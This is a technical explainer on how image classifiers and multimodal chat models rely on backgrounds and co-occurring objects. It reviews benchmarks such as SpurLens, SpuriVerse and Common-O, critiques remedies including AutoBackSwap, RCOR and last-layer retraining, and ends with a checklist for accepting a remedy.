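A multimodal chat model answers questions about an image in free text, so the tester needs a rule for deciding which answers are correct. Many of these models combine an image network like CLIP's with a language model, and they can inherit CLIP's reliance on backgrounds.

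Wang and colleagues asked two early chat models, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, "What is the main object in the image?" and computed the probability each model assigned to each of 20 animal names as the answer. On CounterAnimal, accuracy dropped by 8.3 and 10.0 points, less than for most CLIP models, but accuracy on the easy photographs was only 48.0% and 40.1%. When they instead asked whether each animal was in the picture, accuracy fell sharply because the models often answered "yes" for animals that were absent.

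A yes-or-no test therefore needs pictures without the object as well as pictures with it. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, measure two gaps:

recognition gap = P(yes | object and cue) − P(yes | object, no cue)

hallucination gap = P(yes | cue, no object) − P(yes | neither),

where the cue is something that often accompanies the object, such as a road for a fire hydrant. A model that always answers "yes" recognises every object and has a recognition gap of zero, but the pictures without the object expose it. Hosseini and colleagues ask each question in three wordings and average the answers, which reduces the effect of any one wording.

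Their fire hydrant example shows how the two gaps are related. Llama 3.2, a model from Meta, recognised hydrants in street scenes 96% of the time and hydrants in unusual places, such as a warehouse, 83% of the time. The odds of a "yes" were about five times as high in street scenes. When there was no hydrant, the model reported one about seven times as often in street scenes as in random images. The similar ratios suggest that the model treats the street as evidence of a hydrant whether or not the image contains one, which increases both correct detections and false ones.

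Multiple-choice questions are easier to score, but the tester has to allow for guessing. Scores also depend on the prompt and on details that are easy to overlook. In *SpuriVerse*, a multiple-choice benchmark described below, Llama 3.2 11B scored 42.6% on a set of 1,240 synthetic images in the main results, but 29.8% on the same set in a separate comparison of prompts. The model answered directly both times. Sampling error on that many images is under 3 points either way, so the wording, the settings or the reading of the answers must have differed.

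### Tests of unusual context

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o, a chat model from OpenAI, had answered incorrectly out of 55,911 in existing benchmarks. They used GPT-4o to flag errors that might have come from spurious correlations, and people confirmed 194 of them. In one, GPT-4o called sunny weather rainy because a person was holding an umbrella. For each of the 194 questions, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading cue and ten without it. They kept the 124 questions for which the cue lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 percentage points.

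They tested 15 models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two Qwen-VL models, two sizes each of Qwen2.5-VL and Llama 3.2, and two versions of LLaVA. The table gives some of the results. Random guessing would score 40.7%.

| Model | Ordinary questions | The 124 original questions | Synthetic images with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 15.3% | 47.0% |
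| o3 | 85.5% | 29.0% | 50.0% |
| o4-mini | 82.0% | 33.1% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.6% | 20.2% | 34.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78.8% | 27.4% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 73.1% | 37.9% | 42.6% |

Every model did worse than guessing on the original questions, partly because of how the questions were selected, as with CounterAnimal. GPT-4o had already failed on all of them, and the other models may share many of its mistakes. On the synthetic images, GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 32 points, while Llama's rose by 5. With only 124 questions, each score has a margin of error of up to about 9 points, so the ranking in that column is unreliable.

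Some results can pass the 30-point threshold by chance. A model that was right half the time with or without the cue would still get at least three more images out of ten right without it in about 13% of comparisons. If a question passes when any one of three independent models shows such a gap, about a third of the questions would pass by chance. 64% passed, so many of the effects are probably real. The best test would compare the paired synthetic images, with and without the cue, in models that weren't used to select the questions.

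Only some of the questions concern settings. Yang and colleagues classify 37.1% as involving a large object that draws attention from the right one, and 33.1% as involving objects that usually appear together, such as ski poles and skiing. Background context is a separate category. The models for which they give a breakdown scored below 50% in all three categories.

*SpurLens* starts with an object rather than a model's errors. GPT-4 proposes up to 32 cues, things that often appear with the object, and an object detector ranks photographs by how clearly each cue is visible. Hosseini and colleagues then compare a model's answers at the top and bottom of each ranking and report the cue with the largest gap. They tested GPT-4o mini, Qwen2-VL-7B, Llama 3.2 11B, LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen-3.5-9B, a small 2026 model that is the newest in any of these studies.

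On COCO, GPT-4o mini recognised objects 88.0% of the time with the cue and 67.6% without it. It reported absent objects 26 times as often with the cue as without it, although a ratio like this can be large simply because the rate without the cue is close to zero.

Reporting the largest gap again biases the result upward. With 50 photographs at each end and a true accuracy of 80% at both, the largest of 20 gaps produced by chance alone would average about 15 points. Hosseini and colleagues compared their gaps with a random baseline and found them statistically significant, and people agreed with the detector about the cue in 93% of sampled cases on COCO. The effect therefore likely exists, but its size is less certain. Choosing the cue on half of the photographs and measuring the gap on the other half would give a fairer figure. Hosseini and colleagues also warn against using the gaps to rank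 models, since each model is tested on the cue that affects it most.

In further tests, the models still often reported an object after the researchers had removed the parts of the image that contained it. The image network alone was also biased towards the cues, so the language model is not the only source of the problem.

### Objects that usually appear together

Both benchmarks use existing images, which the models may have trained on. To avoid this problem, Ross, Bordes and colleagues made new images for *What's in Common?* (2025). Four researchers photographed household objects in arbitrary groups against simple backgrounds, and the remaining 55% of the images came from a game engine. In the resulting benchmark, Common-O, a model is given two scenes and must pick from a list the objects that appear in both.

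GPT-4o, LLaVA-OneVision, DeepSeek-VL2, LlamaV-o1, Qwen2.5-VL, Llama 4 Scout, PerceptionLM and QVQ-72B-Preview all did well when asked whether an object was in a single image. GPT-4o had the best score on pairs of scenes, at 35%, and no model scored above about 1% on a harder version with 8 to 16 objects per scene.

These scores understate accuracy on individual objects, because an answer counts only if the whole set of objects is correct. A model with an independent 84% chance of judging each of six listed objects correctly would also score 35%. Ross and colleagues therefore report the rate of wrongly named objects separately.

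The models named absent objects more often when similar objects were in the scene. Ross and colleagues suggest that the models may be relying on which objects appeared together in training. The same result would occur if the models confused objects that look alike, such as a volleyball and a football. A tester could separate the two explanations by photographing a keyboard beside a monitor and then beside a frying pan, and asking each time whether there is a computer mouse. A mouse looks like neither the monitor nor the pan, so more false reports beside the monitor would support the co-occurrence explanation.

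## Checking whether a remedy has worked

A remedy for reliance on backgrounds should make a network's answers depend less on the setting. Higher accuracy in uncommon settings does not prove that the remedy worked, because accuracy also rises if the network is shown larger objects, learns which labels the test accepts, or trains on images much like the test images. The tester therefore has to rule out other causes of the improvement, just as they had to rule out other causes of the original drop in accuracy.

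### Four ways to weaken the link

The simplest remedy is to add photographs of objects in varied settings. In the cow-or-camel calculation, the background matched the animal in 950 of every 1,000 photographs, and it outweighed the shape, which the network read correctly 80% of the time. Adding about 190 photographs of cows on sand and camels on grass per 1,000 would lower the background's odds from 19 to 1 to just under the shape's 4 to 1, and the ideal classifier would then rely on the shape.

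Weighting rare groups more heavily has a similar effect without new photographs. A common rule gives each image the weight *N*/*N*<sub>g</sub>, where *N* is the number of training images and *N*<sub>g</sub> is the number in the image's group. In Waterbirds, a waterbird on land has a weight of 4,795/56, or about 86, compared with 1.4 for a landbird on land. But the training set still has only 56 waterbirds on land, and the network may memorise them.

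Deep feature reweighting (DFR) keeps the network's deep features and retrains only the last layer, on a dataset with equal numbers of images from each group. This can work only if those features already describe the object well enough.

All three need photographs of objects against unusual backgrounds. Swapping backgrounds during training creates such images artificially. Another approach classifies the object and the whole scene separately, then combines the two predictions, without changing the training.

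### Swapping backgrounds automatically

*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) introduced AutoBackSwap, which needs no mismatched photographs. A small network learns to separate objects from backgrounds using a few hundred images (287 were enough for Waterbirds) in which someone has marked each patch as object or background. An inpainting model then fills the hole each object leaves. During training, the method resizes, moves and rotates each object and pastes it onto a background from a randomly chosen class.

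The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for a ResNet50, with and without mismatched birds in the training set.

| Training | With mismatched birds | Without mismatched birds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Standard, with heavy image alteration | 74.3% | 15.9% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Earlier swapping method, given exact outlines | 85.7% | 79.1% |
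| AutoBackSwap | over 92.7% | 92.2% |

DFR nearly matches AutoBackSwap when mismatched birds are available, but when they aren't, it does worse than standard training. A remedy's score therefore depends on whether the training set contains the rare cases, and in practice the rarest may be missing.

Heavy alteration of the images, which included mixing pairs of them and changing colours, is a popular way to add variety, but it made results worse. Roder and Schweighofer suspect that it strengthened the network's reliance on backgrounds. One of the alterations, CutMix, pastes a rectangle from one image into another and divides the label between the two in proportion to their areas. A rectangle of bare water can then be labelled partly "waterbird", which would teach the network to associate water with waterbirds.

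On Spawrious, the generated images of dogs, AutoBackSwap raised worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 72.5% in one test and from 51.3% to 64.3% in another. It made almost no difference in the easiest test (89.1% and 88.9%). CLIP, which was not trained on these images, scored 90.3%, 79.9% and 79.6% in the same three tests. On a new set of synthetic vehicles, accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2%.

These are large gains, but all three test sets consist of composites or generated images. Some of the gain may also come from resizing and rotating the objects rather than from changing their backgrounds. To check this, a tester could run the same procedure but paste each object only onto backgrounds from its own class, much like Mixed-Same in the Backgrounds Challenge. Any gain that remained would not come from breaking the correlation between objects and backgrounds.

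Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, ran a control of this kind for a related method. They pasted each object onto many random backgrounds, averaged CLIP's features across the resulting images, and trained CLIP to produce that average whatever the background. The control was another copy of CLIP trained on the same composites with the same amount of computation, but with ordinary labels. They then fitted a linear classifier to Waterbirds images that showed every bird against its usual background. Worst-group accuracy was 24.5% for the original CLIP, 71.4% for the control and 91.8% for the new method. Ordinary training on the composites was therefore enough to produce about 70% of the improvement, which without the control would have been attributed entirely to the averaging step.

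### Recognising the object and the scene separately

Janouskova and colleagues want to keep the background as evidence for the cases where it helps. Their method, robust context-aware object recognition (RCOR), uses a detector to propose boxes around possible objects. Each box *k* has a score *w*<sub>k</sub> for how likely it is to contain an object. The classifier labels the contents of each box with confidence *p*<sub>k</sub>, and the method picks the box with the highest product *w*<sub>k</sub>*p*<sub>k</sub>. It uses that box's label if

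*w*<sub>k</sub>*p*<sub>k</sub> > *w*₁*p*<sub>F</sub>,

where *w*₁ is the highest score of any box and *p*<sub>F</sub> is the classifier's confidence in its label for the whole image. Otherwise it uses the label for the whole image.

If the chosen box is also the highest-scoring one, the *w* terms cancel and the method picks the label with the higher confidence. In the example of the apple that CLIP misclassified as a tennis ball, CLIP's confidence was 99% in "apple" for the crop and 89% in "tennis ball" for the scene, so the method picks "apple". The rule fails when a background gives the classifier high confidence in a wrong label.

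These are the accuracies for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, without retraining:

| Test photographs | Whole image | Centre crop | Object only | RCOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.9% | 82.2% | 83.4% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% |
| CounterAnimal, easy | 87.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
| CounterAnimal, hard | 71.6% | 76.7% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
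| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 37.5% | 39.3% | 37.9% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 13.8% | 30.0% | 25.6% |

RCOR raised accuracy on the hard CounterAnimal photographs by 6.1 percentage points, but cropping every image to its centre, without locating the object, raised it by 5.1 points. Centre cropping is the default when testing this network, and Janouskova and colleagues had switched it off for their baseline. Compared with default testing, RCOR gained only 1.0 point on these photographs and 0.3 points on ObjectNet. Its 11.9-point advantage on ImageNet-A is much more convincing.

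RCOR also improved accuracy on the easy CounterAnimal photographs. The accuracy gap shrank from 15.6 to 12.3 points, but the drop in log-odds barely changed, from 1.00 to 0.95. Most of the improvement therefore looks like better recognition in general rather than less dependence on backgrounds.

EVA-02, a much larger network, improved only from 85.9% to 86.0% on the hard photographs and lost 0.8 points on ImageNet. Janouskova and colleagues attribute this to mistakes in locating the object. Keeping the context also lowers accuracy when the background is thoroughly misleading. On Spawrious, a network retrained on cropped dogs scored 94.3% from the object alone and 83.0% after combining that answer with the whole image.

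### A closer look at retraining on FOCUS

Kattakinda and Feizi split the FOCUS images at random, retrained the last layer of seven networks on 70% of them, and tested on the other 30%. All seven improved in uncommon settings. For ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, they report gains of 40% on images with one uncommon aspect and 56% on images with two.

The reported gain is probably in percentage points, since the paper reports other differences in accuracy the same way. If ViT-B/16 started at 50%, a gain of 40 points would take it to 90%, while a relative gain of 40% would take it to only 70%. Chance can't explain either gain, because the test set should contain about 1,790 images with one uncommon aspect and 200 with two, and even the smaller group has a margin of error of at most about 7 points.

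The result is consistent with a network that has learned to ignore settings, but part of the gain may come from learning which labels to use. The ten FOCUS classes cover 226 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and the original network is marked wrong whenever it picks one of the other 774. Every training image in FOCUS belongs to one of the ten classes, so retraining lowers the scores of those 774 labels in every setting.

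Retraining can raise accuracy even if the network learns nothing about settings. In a made-up example, the original network gets 50 of 100 photographs right, confuses 20 with another of the ten classes, and gives 30 a label outside those classes, such as "seashore". If retraining rules out the outside labels, and the highest-scoring remaining label is right for 24 of those 30, accuracy rises to 74%. Retraining can also teach the network which labels to use for horses and deer, which make up about 22% of FOCUS and whose ImageNet labels fit poorly.

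The random split also puts similar images in both the training and the test set. These can be photographs of ships on grass from the same search, or several pictures of the same ship. If 70% of the images are used for training and one of five photographs of a ship is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is 1 − 0.3⁴, or about 99%. The network could then classify the test image correctly by recognising that particular ship.

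Kattakinda and Feizi also show heat maps for a retrained ResNet50 that are concentrated on the object. These are weak evidence, because the examples are images that only the retrained network classified correctly, and the maps from before and after retraining are for different labels ("brown bear" and then "tabby cat" for the cat in water). Retraining the last layer leaves the deep features unchanged, so a fair comparison would use the "tabby cat" map from both before and after retraining.

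### Experiments that would settle it

One useful check is to restrict the original network to the 226 accepted labels, without further training, and measure its accuracy again. Any improvement is due to the shorter list of labels.

The tester should also measure the gain on images of objects in common settings. Suppose that retraining raises accuracy from 50% to 90% in uncommon settings and from 75% to 95% in common ones. The gain in common settings is 1.85 in log-odds. The same log-odds gain would raise accuracy in uncommon settings from 50% to 86%, so general improvement would account for 36 of the 40 points.

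Retraining on common images alone would separate the effect of unusual settings from the effect of extra training on the ten classes. A 70% split of FOCUS contains about 9,900 common images and 4,700 uncommon ones. Both training sets should be the same size, so the tester would retrain one network on the 9,900 common images and another on 9,900 images drawn from the whole split.

The most demanding test holds out entire settings. For example, the tester removes every photograph with snow from the training set, for all ten classes, and then tests the network on photographs with snow. Removing only the cars in snow would be a different test, because the network could learn from the remaining photographs that snow means "not a car". *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses such a split for foxes and wolves from NICO++.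 The 2,006 training photographs show the animals on grass, outdoors, on rocks or in water, and the 649 test photographs show them in autumn scenes or dim light. However, the 115 validation images also come from the two held-out settings, so choosing a model by its validation accuracy would use information about those settings.

| Comparison | If the network now relies less on settings | If it has mainly adapted to FOCUS |
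|---|---|---|
| Original network, limited to 226 labels | Accuracy rises little | Accuracy rises a lot without retraining |
| Gain on common images, in log-odds | Much smaller than on uncommon images | About the same |
| Retraining on common images only | Helps much less in uncommon settings | Helps about as much |
| Whole settings held out | Most of the gain remains | Most of the gain disappears |
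| Related photographs kept on one side of the split | Most of the gain remains | The gain shrinks |

### Benchmarks that disagree

Even a well-controlled gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) examined published results from SubpopBench, a software library that compares 22 training methods. One of these methods, DFR, had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds but the second lowest on NICO++. Across all the methods, scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated.

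Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a benchmark:

- Standard training should fail on it, meaning that accuracy differs considerably between groups.
- It should separate methods, giving them different worst-group accuracies.
- It should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and differently from dissimilar ones. They call this convergent validity.

The last requirement needs a measure of similarity. The strength of the correlation is not enough, because its effect also depends on how easily the network can recognise the background and the object, as in the cow-or-camel calculation. Bell and colleagues therefore train two copies of the same network and compute

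K = log [P(Y | X, M<sub>RW</sub>) / P(Y | X, M<sub>ERM</sub>)],

where X and Y are the images and correct labels of the worst test group. M<sub>ERM</sub> is the copy with standard training, and M<sub>RW</sub> is the copy trained with rare groups weighted more heavily. K is high when weighting makes the correct labels much more probable.

Waterbirds has a K of 1.32. If K is an average per image, as the size of the published values suggests, the weighted network typically gives the correct label about 3.7 times the probability that the standard network does. For example, it might give 75% instead of 20%, since ln(0.75/0.20) = 1.32. NICO++ has a K of −0.47, so weighting made the correct labels less probable there. The spurious correlation is evidently not what makes NICO++ hard, so a method designed to remove it is unlikely to do well there.

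K changed as expected in tests on altered versions of Waterbirds. It rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation between bird type and background or added noise to the birds, and fell when they added noise to the backgrounds.

To measure convergent validity, they correlated the methods' scores on one benchmark with their scores on each of the others. They then measured how fast this correlation falls as the difference in K grows. A value of 0.41 means the correlation falls by 0.41 for each unit of difference in K.

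| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups, standard training | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds (urban and rural backgrounds) | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| Backgrounds Challenge set | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |

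The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points.

### Why the Backgrounds Challenge set failed

The Backgrounds Challenge set failed all three requirements. Its groups had nearly equal accuracy under standard training, the methods scored about the same, and its agreement with other benchmarks hardly depended on K.

K is probably close to zero because SubpopBench has no background labels for these images, so the methods treat each of the nine object classes as a group. The worst group is then the hardest class rather than a class on the wrong background. Weighting the groups only changes the balance between classes, which has little effect if they are similar in size.

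The failure therefore concerns this use of the images, because SubpopBench's scoring leaves out the original comparison between fitting and unfitting backgrounds.

### How far to trust K

K requires group labels and becomes less reliable when they contain errors. It also depends on the network, so values from different kinds of network aren't comparable. Bell and colleagues acknowledge these limits and note that a few outliers can inflate a standard deviation. They set no explicit threshold for passing, but they count a spread between methods of 2.16 points as a failure and one of 2.96 points as a pass.

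Some of the evidence for convergent validity comes from Waterbirds and Citybirds, which use the same birds and group sizes and were built the same way. They were therefore almost certain to have similar K values and to rank methods similarly, which raises the scores of both.

Chance may explain some of the disagreement over NICO++. Bell and colleagues list worst-group accuracies of 33.33%, 35.56% and 37.78% for three methods, which correspond to 15, 16 and 17 correct answers out of 45. They trained each method three times, so the worst group may have only 15 test images. If so, one extra correct answer across the three runs could change the ranking. The best method on Waterbirds also varies. In Bell and colleagues' own table, it is LISA, which blends pairs of training images, rather than DFR.

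They recommend choosing a method by its results on the valid benchmark whose K is closest to that of one's own data. This is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak. Choosing this way did at least as well as averaging over benchmarks in five of eight trials, but it was never more than 1.1 points ahead of the better average, and on MetaShift it was 7.7 points behind.

Later work supports the view that benchmarks measure different things. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) argues that group-based methods have an advantage when the data has a simple cue that shifts strongly, as in Waterbirds, but lose it when the shifts are subtle and involve many features. The benefit also shrank with more data in its experiment with coloured digits, where the best remedy beat standard training by 5.5 points with 500 training images and by 1.5 points with 2,000. Yang and colleagues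 object that the usual benchmarks each cover one narrow task and a few spurious features known in advance. A high score on them is therefore weak evidence that a remedy works on cues nobody has listed.

### A checklist for accepting a remedy

- Compare it with a strong baseline that has the same starting weights, image preparation and tuning. Published worst-group accuracies for standard training of a ResNet50 on Waterbirds include 60.0%, 74.9% and 88.5%, the last on a corrected version of the dataset. A method that reaches 90% could claim a gain of 30 points or of 1.5.
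- Train a control on the same images with the same amount of computation, leaving out only the step that is supposed to help.
- Find out who used group labels, and when. Bell and colleagues chose each method's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation images, while Roder and Schweighofer used ordinary validation accuracy. Waterbirds has 599 mismatched birds in its validation set and only 240 in its training set, so tuning or retraining on the validation set gives a method much more information about the rare cases. If the eventual user will have no group labels, tune without them.
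- Report accuracy in common settings, including cases where context helps. When Janouskova and colleagues gave SigLIP 2, a relative of CLIP, only the detected object, its accuracy on Hard ImageNet fell from 74.4% to 57.3%.
- Test whether the network has switched to another cue. Swapping backgrounds can't remove a cue inside the object's outline. If the outline of a horse usually includes its rider, the network may learn to rely on riders, so test horses without riders too. Zaazou and Thomas note that their method works only when the cue can be separated from the object, and that it makes CLIP worse at recognising backgrounds.
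- Test on real photographs from settings that played no part in training or tuning, and on at least two benchmarks whose groups are large enough to rank methods.
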